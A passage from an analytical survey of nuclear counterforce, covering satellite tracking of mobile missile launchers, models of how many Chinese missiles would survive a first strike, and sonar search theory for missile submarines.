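| Cost over 20 years, in 2007 dollars | $26–40 billion | $66–94 billion |

Even with 21 satellites and ideal software, a vehicle could drive undetected more than a third of the time. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that none of the constellations it examined could practically track individual vehicles. These constellations could report the movements of a division or corps, for which one observation every ten minutes may be enough, but following a single vehicle may require one every ten seconds.

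### The argument over Lieber and Press

A decade later, Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that a range of technologies, well beyond radar satellites, was nevertheless eroding states' ability to hide their nuclear weapons. In a later restatement, Press describes drones that circle for long periods outside a country's airspace, and ground sensors near important sites that pick up the vibration, noise or radiation of a passing vehicle. Constant observation in peacetime also gives analysts a record of how a missile unit normally behaves, which helps them follow it in a crisis. Press suggests that growth in computing power may matter most, because it lets analysts search far more data for faint patterns.

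As their worked example, Lieber and Press analysed how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but thought it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

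That is a large concession. North Korea is small and has a coast on either side, so aircraft can watch much of it without crossing its borders. China is about eighty times larger, and aircraft outside its airspace cannot watch launchers deep in the interior. Sensors with a road in view may also fail to spot or recognise a launcher on it. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's weapons, questioned whether the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to the people who needed it in time to act.

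Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged the case for a new era in an exchange of letters with its proponents, published in 2018 in *Physics and Society*, a publication of the American Physical Society. They accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but said that experts had known this for decades, so the case rested on sensors. On sensors, they found only a list of trends that all favoured the side doing the searching. They argued that hiding would improve too, and that electronic warfare and attacks on satellites might weaken the sensors. Without a comparison of the two sides, they saw no reason to think the searchers would win.

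Lieber and Press agreed in their reply that countermeasures could work, but argued that hiding had become harder. A missile crew deep inside its own country once had little to fear from enemy sensors, but now has to time its moves around a growing number of radar satellites and deal with ground sensors too. Rich countries would manage this more easily than poor ones. They added that many states keep mobile missiles in hardened shelters, which would be prime targets in a disarming strike.

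The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because if a wealthy defender can keep its launchers hidden, the new era is mainly a problem for states like North Korea. The reply also leaves open how much harder hiding has become, which is the comparison Carr and MacDonald asked for.

In the same exchange, the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that nothing described in the article threatened submarine-based missiles. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and that a boat built today must also evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, criticized Lieber and Press for assuming that past progress in listening and data processing would continue, and for ignoring the limits set by physics. They argued that any serious assessment has to start with the greatest distance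 at which a searcher could detect an American submarine, which Lieber and Press had not tried to estimate. Their complaint resembles Carr and MacDonald's objection that a list of improving technologies cannot replace a calculation for a particular sensor and target.

### MacDonald's simulation

Thomas MacDonald made such a calculation for radar satellites and mobile launchers in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. He linked several models so that the output of one became the input of the next.

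He first designed a set of radar constellations and simulated their orbits. He then estimated how well each could detect launchers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an encounter many times under randomly chosen conditions and counts the detections. This method suits the problem because a radar's chance of detecting a vehicle depends on conditions that change from one pass to the next, such as the viewing angle and the vehicle's speed.

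Another model represented the attacker's uncertainty about where the launchers were. The Stanton Foundation proposal, which has much in common with the thesis, describes an attacker who assigns a probability to each place a launcher could be and revises the probabilities after every look, including looks that find nothing. If a launcher is equally likely to have taken any of four roads, and a radar that detects launchers 90 percent of the time checks three of them and finds nothing, the chance that the launcher is on the fourth rises from 25 to 77 percent. The estimate becomes less useful as time passes without another look, because the launcher could have moved farther.

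MacDonald planned the attack as a barrage in which the warheads' lethal areas tiled the region where a launcher might be. He simulated attacks on two opponents, one roughly equal to the attacker and one weaker, using forces based on real arsenals, and from these worked out how many satellites the attacker would need.

MacDonald found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. This is in line with earlier estimates, since scaling the Congressional Budget Office's 21-satellite design up to 50, with the development cost unchanged, gives roughly $140–200 billion in 2007 dollars. But he also found that the defender could defeat even a constellation of that size with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had. He thought current or future radar satellites were unlikely to do much to undermine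 mobile missiles.

### What launchers can do about satellites

The simplest countermeasure is to move when no satellite is overhead. Orbits are predictable, and Joel Wit, a former American diplomat who has often met North Korean officials, told The World that they know when satellites fly over their installations. Very few commercial satellite pictures showed the preparations for several missile launches near the North Korean port of Sinpo in 2015 and 2016. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a tool built to find out whether the crews were exploiting gaps in satellite coverage or whether there were simply too few pictures to catch them. The tool calculated when commercial optical satellites could see the port.

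The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that Lieber and Press played down these gaps. If a launcher drives only during the gaps and hides between them, the attacker cannot locate it while it stays hidden. By Li's method, two unseen half-hour drives at 40 km/h would raise the number of warheads needed to destroy it from one to about 144. However, launchers that move only during gaps are stationary most of the time, and crews ordered to disperse quickly cannot wait for the next gap.

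Tunnels and shelters hide launchers from every kind of satellite sensor, but they are expensive to build and cannot move. If the attacker finds all the entrances, it can target them without knowing which tunnels are occupied. The defender therefore needs many more shelters than launchers, or has to keep some shelters secret.

A decoy launcher costs far less than a real one. But to stay convincing for weeks, it has to drive and park like a real one, preferably with an escort, so the defender has to find crews and vehicles for it. Alternatively, the defender can make the real launcher look ordinary. In the 1980s, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Even with the best satellite pictures, an attacker could not have distinguished it from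 the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. The disguise limits the size of the missile, and a visible escort of armed guards would give the launcher away.

Jammers drown out a radar's echoes with noise on the same frequency. The Stanton Foundation proposal lists them among the countermeasures that are inexpensive or already exist. But a jammer signals that something worth hiding may be nearby, and satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing how its signal reaches several of them. Using jammers for weeks in peacetime would also be provocative. They make more sense in a crisis, when the defender needs to hide its launchers for only a few hours while they scatter.

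Launchers have to keep their own radios quiet for the same reason. Crews can send very short bursts, hop between frequencies or plug into a buried cable. Fetter and Sankaran think the defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce the traffic. Keeping radios quiet weakens the link to the crew. For example, a launcher that depends on cables can receive orders only where it can plug into one.

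Shooting down satellites is the most drastic option. It would open gaps in a small constellation's coverage, but it would also be an act of war, perhaps at a time when the defender hopes to avoid one. It works less well against large constellations because their owner can replace losses. Fetter and Sankaran note that SpaceX already launches 60 Starlink communication satellites on a single rocket.

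The attacker has no good way to find out in advance which of these measures would work. Fetter and Sankaran note that the defender may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so software trained on peacetime images could fail in war. Press replies that algorithms will improve with more data, and that even sceptics of AI accept that the operators of nuclear forces will feel less sure of their own concealment. Both can be right, but the doubt is a bigger problem for the attacker, which has far less room for error.

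### Cheaper satellites and the American programmes

Cost has long been an obstacle to tracking from space, and it led Congress to cancel an early American radar programme. It is a weaker obstacle now because both launches and satellites have become cheaper. According to Fetter and Sankaran, putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Each additional large radar satellite in the constellation studied by the Congressional Budget Office would have cost about $1 billion. By the time Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024, the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites, each weighing 85 kg and costing $5–10 million, with a resolution as fine as 0.25 metres. At least four other companies had announced similar constellations.

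Each of these small radars can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one covers per orbit, so matching 50 of the Congressional Budget Office's satellites would take about 5,000 of them. At ICEYE's prices, they would cost $25–50 billion to build. That is well below MacDonald's total, but his figure covers the whole system, while this one excludes ground stations, analysis and regular replacements. A constellation of that size is no longer implausible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in April 2024.

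A few hundred small radars would already leave far fewer gaps than 21 large ones, because revisit time depends mainly on the number of satellites. They would be good at checking a list of suspected hiding places every few minutes but worse at watching every road, because each covers little area and its small antenna makes slow vehicles hard to separate from the ground.

The U.S. Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are developing satellites specifically to track moving vehicles. The satellites are meant to replace the JSTARS radar aircraft, which did this work until 2023. GovExec's *Space Force to launch ground target-tracking satellites 'in the next year'* (2025) reported a senior officer's statement in August 2025 that the first would launch within a year. A Space Force spokesperson then told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first dedicated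 satellites would not launch before 2028. The earlier satellites could help with the mission, but the government had built them mainly for other purposes.

The public budget is small compared with MacDonald's estimate. The Space Force requested more than $1 billion in research funds for ground tracking in fiscal 2026, and Congress cut this to $719 million while moving some money to procurement, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. For fiscal 2027, it requested $1 billion to buy ground-tracking satellites and more than $7 billion for satellites that track aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI*. SpaceX has a $4.16 billion agreement for the aircraft-tracking satellites, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator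 Program*. Those satellites would be more useful for tracking bombers already in flight than mobile missile launchers.

These sums are not enough to infer the size of the ground-tracking constellation. A billion dollars would buy one satellite at the Congressional Budget Office's price or at least a hundred at ICEYE's. The technical details are classified, as is any contribution from the National Reconnaissance Office (Breaking Defense, 2026).

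MacDonald's cost estimate is the most outdated of his findings, since a rich state could probably now afford enough radar satellites to leave only short gaps in coverage. His estimate that tracking takes at least dozens of satellites still stands, because it follows from how orbits work and how far a launcher can drive between observations. His conclusion about countermeasures partly holds. More satellites make it harder to move unseen and less useful to shoot a few of them down, but they don't help find launchers hidden in tunnels or disguised as ordinary lorries. His confidence that mobile missiles will remain secure against future constellations therefore depends on defenders using tunnels and disguise well.

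An attacker might also avoid continuous tracking by striking before the launchers leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for dispersal could tempt a government to do this if it believed war was imminent. Detecting those preparations would require only frequent images of a limited number of known bases, which small radar satellites are well suited to provide.

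## Models of how many Chinese missiles would survive

Finding launchers is only one stage of a disarming strike. Analysts build nuclear exchange models to estimate how many weapons the attacked country could still fire. These models combine the chance of detection with the other factors that affect the strike's outcome. China is well suited to such modeling because until recently it had so few long-range missiles that an American planner could at least imagine destroying them all.

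### From launchers to working warheads

The inputs to an exchange model include the size of the force and its alert level, meaning the share of launchers that have left their garrisons with warheads fitted. Another input is the probability that the attacker detects each launcher. The accuracy of the attacking warheads and the hardness of the target determine the chance of destroying a located launcher. The last input is reliability, the share of surviving missiles that would receive the order, launch and deliver a working warhead.

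Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each and sends 80 of them out in a crisis. The attacker destroys the 20 left in their garrisons. It detects half of the 80 dispersed launchers and destroys 90 percent of those, or 36, which leaves 44. If 80 percent of the survivors work as intended, the country can retaliate with about 35 warheads.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, enough warheads survive if the number left after the exchange is at least the number needed to do "unacceptable damage". The model estimates only the number left, so it does not show whether 35 is enough.

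### Wu's three cases

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang calculated how well China could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 and after American ones in 2000 and 2010. Wu is a political scientist in Beijing who previously spent six years as a missile engineer. Between the 2000 and 2010 cases, China introduced the DF-31 family, its first solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles on road-mobile launchers.

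China's forces were especially vulnerable in 2000. The new mobile missiles had made them less vulnerable by 2010, but China still could not be sure of landing even one warhead on the United States. Its ability to retaliate was not assured in any of the three years modeled.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020), the number of missiles that would survive depends heavily on whether the attack comes in peacetime or after China has raised its alert level, which analysts expect it to do only in a crisis. A surprise attack would catch most of the launchers in their garrisons, with their warheads in storage.

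Wu assumes that in a crisis the launchers would disperse to underground sites prepared in advance. Unlike the moving launchers in Li's scenario, a launcher in a tunnel is stationary, so an attacker who knows which tunnel it is in can aim at it. The attacker can watch for the launcher at the garrison gate, on the road and at the site itself. If each of these gives the attacker an independent 30 percent chance of finding out where a launcher is, it will locate about 66 percent of the launchers.

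Tong Zhao calculated in *Science & Global Security* that underground facilities could protect China's shorter-range nuclear forces from an American strike with conventional weapons. Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, went further in 2020, saying that China's "underground Great Wall" of tunnels and its other defences amounted to a credible second strike, according to Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. Zhao's result is compatible with Wu's, because a nuclear warhead can destroy tunnels that a conventional one cannot. Wang's claim contradicts Wu's, but he was describing a policy success at a public forum and offered no comparable calculation.

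### Did China want assured retaliation?

Wu infers from his result that Chinese leaders must have considered a fairly small chance of retaliation sufficient for deterrence. He reasons that if they had thought retaliation had to be certain, they would have used the decades they had to build more missiles or keep warheads fitted, and they did neither.

Wu set out the theory behind this in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). China relied on an attacker never being confident of complete success. That doubt had to be large enough to deter, so the required probability of retaliation lay between zero and 100 percent. The later model suggests that China's threshold was near the bottom of that range. In a 2019 talk, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Merits of Uncertainty* (2019) summarises, Wu gave two reasons for this. China put weight on the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using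 nuclear weapons, and its leaders cared more about political control of the warheads than about their survivability.

This inference can be challenged, because a state can have a vulnerable force without having chosen one. China was poor, and solid-fuelled missiles are hard to build. But China also built missiles more slowly than American intelligence repeatedly predicted, which suggests that the slow pace was partly a choice. It is harder to rule out that China's leaders never calculated the odds and thought they were safer than they were. In that case, Wu's model would show the true odds but not the odds the leaders were willing to accept.

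China's recent expansion could mean that the threshold has risen, or that the same threshold has become harder to meet. In a Harvard seminar announced in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu argued that American progress in counterforce and missile defence would probably force China to improve its weapons, and if necessary add to them, to keep its deterrent at the same level. Even so, 320 new silos seem to be more than China would need for that purpose.

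### The calculation for 2025 and 2035

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, applies Wu's model to China's 2025 force and to a projected 2035 force. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, China had 124 road-mobile intercontinental launchers in 2025 and only about 30 warheads for its 320 new silos.

CSIS expects no silo to survive an American strike on the 2025 force. For 2035, it initially assumes that half the silo missiles have warheads fitted in peacetime, but even if all of them did, only two or three would survive. Lieber and Press's estimate for submarine warheads implies a similar result, with three or four of 350 silos surviving if two warheads were aimed at each. By Press's estimate, two Minuteman warheads per silo would leave 14.

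Very few of the mobile missiles would survive a first strike in peacetime, but more would survive if they were on high alert. CSIS calculates that in the 2030s at most 22 launchers on high alert would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. It assumes that American surveillance will keep improving and that Chinese planners will stay cautious about how many of their warheads would work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about surveillance. Twenty-two surviving launchers would be one in six of those China had in January 2026, and CSIS assumes a considerably bigger force by 2035, so the United States would have to destroy more than five in six after they had dispersed. MacDonald's simulation, in which cheap countermeasures defeated even 50 radar satellites, gives little reason to expect such success against launchers that keep moving and hiding. It is more plausible against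 launchers that go from known garrisons to prepared sites, especially if the attacker has had years to find those sites. The low number of survivors therefore depends partly on how China is thought to operate its launchers, which it could change more quickly than it could build new ones.

CSIS expects the rest of China's force to add little. The bombers cannot reach the United States, and China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time. CSIS thinks that in a crisis, American and allied navies would probably confine the submarines to protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. But each submarine carries 12 missiles, so one submarine that survived within range would increase the number of surviving missiles by more than a third.

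CSIS concludes that China has not substantially improved its ability to retaliate relative to the size of its buildup. In absolute terms, however, the missiles that survive a strike in the 2030s could be nearly as numerous as China's entire 2015 force of mobile missiles able to reach American cities, which *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) puts at about 25. This fits Wu's expectation in 2019 that the United States was very unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

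### Warheads held back for Russia

The United States could not use its whole arsenal against China because it would still have to deter Russia. CSIS assumes the United States would hold back half its deployed weapons and finds that a strike on China would use up too many of the rest.

According to Kristensen and Korda's figures, the United States has about 1,370 warheads on its submarine and land-based missiles, and China has 343 silos. Targeting each silo with two warheads would take 686, one more than half the US total, so half would leave none for mobile launchers, garrisons or command posts. An attacker could load more warheads onto its missiles, or save some by skipping the empty silos if it knew which they were.

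Conventional cruise missiles would be of limited use in making up the shortage, according to CSIS, because they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inland and a war with China might already have depleted them. Aircraft and drones could wait over an area for a mobile launcher to appear, but only if the United States controlled the air above it.

*U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) argues that the survival of China's weapons depends more on American intelligence than on either side's warhead numbers, and that changing either arsenal by half would make little difference. That was reasonable when comparing totals of 5,244 American and 500 Chinese warheads and assuming that the United States had warheads to spare. But if the United States must keep half its warheads in reserve, China's silos help protect its mobile missiles by drawing warheads away from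 them, even though almost none of the silos would survive.

### Missile defence against the remainder

A strike that destroys most of a force can make retaliation small enough for missile defences to handle. Li and Wu (2024) put the American homeland system at 44 to 64 interceptors. If the defender fires four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can engage 16 warheads. The CSIS calculation leaves China with fewer than 30 working warheads, so the system could stop more than half of them, though it would hardly matter against China's full arsenal.

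Glaser and Fetter call this combination damage limitation. The attacker destroys what it can on the ground and tries to intercept the rest, so it needs to destroy only enough launchers to bring the retaliation within the capacity of its defences. CSIS notes that an attack by 30 warheads is within the range that supporters of better American defences want future systems to stop.

A defense that can engage 16 warheads may not stop them all. If each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of a hit, four interceptors have a 94 percent chance of stopping one warhead, but the chance of stopping all 16 is only 36 percent. Decoys could make defense much harder. Li and Wu describe light balloons that look like warheads to radar and could draw interceptors away from the real ones. Since American radars have mostly faced the incoming missiles, a decoy has needed to resemble a warhead only from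 the front. A radar in South Korea can see Chinese missiles bound for the United States from behind, which may force China to build costlier decoys that resemble warheads from both directions.

### Changing the detection probability

The table uses the earlier hypothetical force of 100 launchers, 80 of them dispersed. Only the chance of detecting each dispersed launcher varies. The last column assumes that missile defences stop 16 warheads without a miss. All the figures are averages.

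| Chance of detection | Surviving launchers | Working warheads | Warheads that get past defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 58 | 42 |
| 30% | 58 | 47 | 31 |
| 50% | 44 | 35 | 19 |
| 70% | 30 | 24 | 8 |
| 90% | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 0 |

If detection improves from 50 to 70 percent, the country needs about 149 launchers instead of 100 to keep 35 working warheads. At 90 percent it needs about 290. Most of the other inputs matter less. With 100 launchers and 50 percent detection, raising reliability from 80 to 90 percent adds only four or five warheads. If the attacker destroys every launcher it detects, the number of working warheads falls only from 35 to 32.

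Alert level can matter even more than detection. If only ten of the 100 launchers are dispersed when the attack comes, about four warheads survive and work, even though the attacker still detects only half of the dispersed launchers. This is why Wu's and CSIS's results both differ so much between peacetime and a crisis.

The attacker still faces a risk of retaliation where the table shows zero. With 90 percent detection, chance alone gives about a 9 percent probability that more than 16 warheads work. The attacker also would not know the detection rate. If it thinks the rate is between 50 and 90 percent, it should expect 12 to 35 working warheads. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) recommend handling such uncertainty by giving each input a range of values and carrying the ranges through to the result, and they rework Wu's model to show how.

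### Launch on warning, miscounts and acceptable loss

The calculations assume that China waits for the attack to land. If it launched on warning, the estimate that almost no silo missiles survive would no longer apply. The 2020 edition of a Chinese military textbook treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. CSIS doubts that China can launch on warning reliably yet, since it has only three early-warning satellites. But even if only ten silo missiles got away and 80 percent of them worked, they would add eight warheads to a total that CSIS puts below 30.

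The models also assume that the attacker knows how many targets there are. Suppose the country in the example has ten more launchers, hidden where the attacker isn't looking. These would also add eight working warheads. With 90 percent detection, the average would rise from 12 working warheads to 20, more than the defences can engage.

No model can determine how much loss a government would accept. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Glaser and Fetter point out that this standard mostly reflected the diminishing damage from extra warheads, rather than an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. In 2016 they thought the United States could easily deny China assured destruction by that standard, because it needed only to halve the damage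 that China's missiles could do.

They also cite calculations that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of the American population. Thirty warheads with the 425-kiloton yield that CSIS gives would devastate about as much area as 17 one-megaton weapons. China would therefore fall well short of McNamara's threshold but could still kill tens of millions of people.

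## Search theory and the sound of submarines

A single surviving missile submarine can defeat an otherwise successful first strike. The attacker has to find it under water, where the cameras and radars that threaten mobile launchers hardly work. Light and radar waves penetrate sea water to between a few centimetres and about 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine detection in a warming ocean. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands. Submarines also leave wakes and disturb the Earth's magnetic field, but these traces are much harder to detect from a distance, so navies have hunted submarines mainly by sound since the Second World War.

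### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so the hunter stays hidden, but it measures only the direction of the sound. A faint noise could come from a quiet boat nearby or a loud one far away. To estimate the distance, the hunter has to change course and see how the direction shifts, or compare readings with another listener.

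Active sonar emits a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, and the method works even against a boat that makes almost no noise. However, only a little of the sound that reaches the target bounces back, and it weakens further on the return trip. The target's crew can therefore usually detect the sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect them, and avoid it.

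A hunter in hostile waters reveals its position when it uses active sonar, but a defender close to home risks less by doing so. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, *Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2025) describes how a defender can place silent receivers away from the transmitter. An intruder can then locate the transmitter from its pulses, but not the receivers.

### What determines detection range

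Engineers quieten a submarine by isolating its machinery from the hull and reducing the noise of its propeller. Hull coatings absorb some of the sound from active sonar. A 10-decibel reduction in noise is a tenfold cut in sound power. If sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts the range at which a hunter can detect it to a tenth.

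The hunter must also distinguish the submarine from the noise of ships, waves and sea life. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, according to Stefanick. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia and Norway, background noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has grown. By the same simple rule, a 10-decibel rise cuts detection range by about two thirds. Once a submarine is quiet enough to be lost in this background, further quieting brings little benefit. Nuclear-powered submarines are already so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

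Differences in temperature, salt and pressure also bend sound towards water where it travels more slowly. This can trap sound in a layer near the surface and leave a shadow zone beneath, where a submarine can hide from a ship's sonar. East of Hainan, the Chinese island with a missile submarine base, a small change in direction can alter how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Stefanick thinks such variations can reduce passive detection range more than decades of quieting have.

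Warming seas could change these patterns. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulated how sound would travel in 2070–2099 compared with 1970–1999. In the simulations, detection became significantly harder in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. The South China Sea showed no significant change. The simulations held everything else equal, including sonar quality.

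A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites illustrates how uncertain detection ranges are. It estimated how far American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The table combines its results for two methods of processing the sound.

| Type of sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
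| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Two seabed arrays could cover the strait if each can detect a slow submarine 63 km away, but it would take 25 if the range is 5 km.

### The random-search formula

Suppose a submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in an area *A*, and moves without noticing the searcher. The searcher travels at speed *v* and detects anything within a strip of width *W*, so in time *t* it sweeps an area of *Wvt*. A sonar with a range of 5 km, about the upper end of what Stefanick gives for one active sonar in the Yellow Sea, sweeps a strip 10 km wide.

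If the submarine stayed still, the searcher could sail up and down in parallel lines, as if mowing a lawn, and be certain of finding it once *Wvt* equalled *A*. But a moving submarine may enter water that the searcher has already covered, so the searcher can never rule any of it out. Each new stretch of water offers the same small chance of an encounter, and the submarine's chance of escaping is the product of its chances of escaping each one. The probability of detection is therefore

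P = 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*)

For example, 50 searchers that each sweep a strip 10 km wide at 10 km/h cover 120,000 square km in 24 hours. If the submarine is somewhere in 1,000,000 square km, *Wvt*/*A* is 0.12, and the searchers have about an 11 percent chance of finding it. Fifty searchers is slightly more than the American fleet of 48 attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines.

An exhaustive search for a stationary target would take these searchers 200 hours, or just over eight days. After the same time, a random search has only a 63 percent chance of success, because the searchers spend much of their effort on water they have already covered. A 95 percent chance requires *Wvt*/*A* to be about 3, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. That takes three times as long as the exhaustive search, or 25 days. A 99 percent chance takes 4.6 times as long, or 38 days.

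A disarming strike requires finding the whole fleet. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 14 submarines, an attacker would need a 99.25 percent chance of finding each one, which would take about 41 days. The attacker would also have to keep following every submarine it found until it had found the last.

Doubling the searchers' speed should halve these times, but a faster boat makes more noise and has more trouble hearing faint sounds, so *W* shrinks. Better information about where to look is more useful. Narrowing the search to a tenth of the area helps as much as having ten times as many boats.

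### From a detection to a track

The formula assumes that the searcher recognises a submarine whenever it comes within range and never mistakes anything else for one. In practice, sonar software has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target. If it makes a million decisions an hour and one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the crew gets ten false alarms an hour.

A longer microphone array or more listening time can reduce false alarms without causing the crew to miss more submarines. But a submarine can carry or tow only so much equipment, and a long wait may be impractical when the target is moving. Changing ocean conditions also distort the signal across long arrays and over long listening times.

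A detection gives the hunter an estimated position with an area of uncertainty around it. If later detections fit the path a submarine might take, software can link them into a track. But false alarms sometimes fit such a path too, producing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Stefanick explains that if false alarms become dense enough, the software can lose the real targets even with unlimited computing power. The density at which this happens differs from one system to another.

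One remedy is to combine the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a target is there. This works better against faint sounds than combining only each sensor's own detections, but it requires sending far more data, often over links that an enemy can jam or cut.

If a hunter loses contact with a submarine, the area where the submarine could be soon grows faster than the hunter can search it. A submarine moving away at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 314 square km after one hour and 31,400 square km after ten. A hunter sweeping a strip 10 km wide at the same speed would cover at most 1,000 square km in those ten hours.

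### Trailing and tagging

A hunter can avoid the search by waiting outside a known base and following each missile submarine as it leaves. American attack submarines trailed Soviet boats during the Cold War, and Stefanick agrees that starting at the port greatly increases the hunter's confidence. Brookes (2026), who heads the US Office of Naval Intelligence, reports in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* that Chinese military academics consider the risk of detection especially high when submarines leave port.

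Trailing a submarine is difficult because passive sonar measures only direction. The hunter has to manoeuvre around its target to work out the distance, which requires moving faster than the target without being heard. American boats could do this when they were much quieter than Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks that the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China, and that long covert trails are unreliable without it.

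Trailing also takes at least one hunter for every missile submarine at sea, with others to relieve it. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the American submarine force, testified at a March 2026 hearing that the United States had over 20 submarines at sea that day (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Part of Your World*, 2026). That figure includes missile submarines, so the number of attack submarines at sea and available for trailing was well below the fleet's 48.

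Uncrewed underwater vehicles could in principle provide enough vessels to trail missile submarines, but each would have to keep up with its target quietly for weeks, and most lack the endurance. Several vehicles could locate the target together, but the signals they exchanged might reveal them. Stefanick considers reliable trailing by such vehicles unlikely for another decade or two.

A defender can check whether its missile submarine is being trailed by sending it past friendly sensors, since any boat following it has to come within their range too. American intelligence analysts in the Cold War called this "delousing".

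A hunter might instead attach a device to the submarine that would report the submarine's position. But if the hunter could detect the tag's sound or laser signal, the defender could too. The hunter would also have to attach the tag unnoticed, probably in or near a guarded port, and the defender could inspect the hull with underwater robots. Stefanick concludes that tagging is very unlikely.

He is confident partly because he assumes that states can get their submarines safely from port to deep or protected water, though he acknowledges that the procedures for doing so are largely a matter of speculation. The assumption is much safer for the United States, whose submarines sail directly into the open ocean, than for Russia and China, whose bases are close to American allies.

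### Open ocean or bastion

Cote argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that a submarine's ability to hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American missile submarines patrol alone in the Atlantic and Pacific, where they have access to tens of millions of square kilometres. The 50 searchers in the earlier example would need about two years to have a 95 percent chance of finding one submarine in 30 million square kilometres. China has only six nuclear-powered attack submarines and at least two that carry cruise missiles, according to Brookes.

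Seif described all the American submarines at sea as "unlocated". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a navy cannot always know when an enemy has found one of its boats. But the size of the search area supports his claim. To find the submarines, an adversary would need either a huge force of searchers or a sensor with a far longer range.

The United States spends a great deal of money on this security, both to build quiet submarines and to do the skilled work that keeps them quiet. The Navy has made the next class of missile submarine its highest shipbuilding priority. Because the submarines are quiet, the Navy does not have to use its other ships to protect them.

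Russia and China rely more on bastions, sea areas near home that their navies defend. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is thought to use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. A smaller patrol area makes a submarine easier to find, so the defender has to make the search dangerous. Aircraft, surface ships, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors can threaten the searching forces, while air defences on land keep enemy aircraft away.

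Against these defences, an attack submarine must detect a missile submarine before it is detected itself. Suppose that in any hour, the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect the intruder as the intruder is to detect a missile submarine. If both searches are random, the defender makes the first detection 75 percent of the time. The defender can improve those odds by adding sensors close to its own shore, whereas the attacker has to risk more submarines to improve its own.

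Decoys can prolong the search. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 km, though it is unclear whether the Russian navy operates it. Even a loop of recorded submarine noise could be convincing, because shallow water filters out high frequencies over long distances, and with them some of the details that would distinguish a recording from a real boat.

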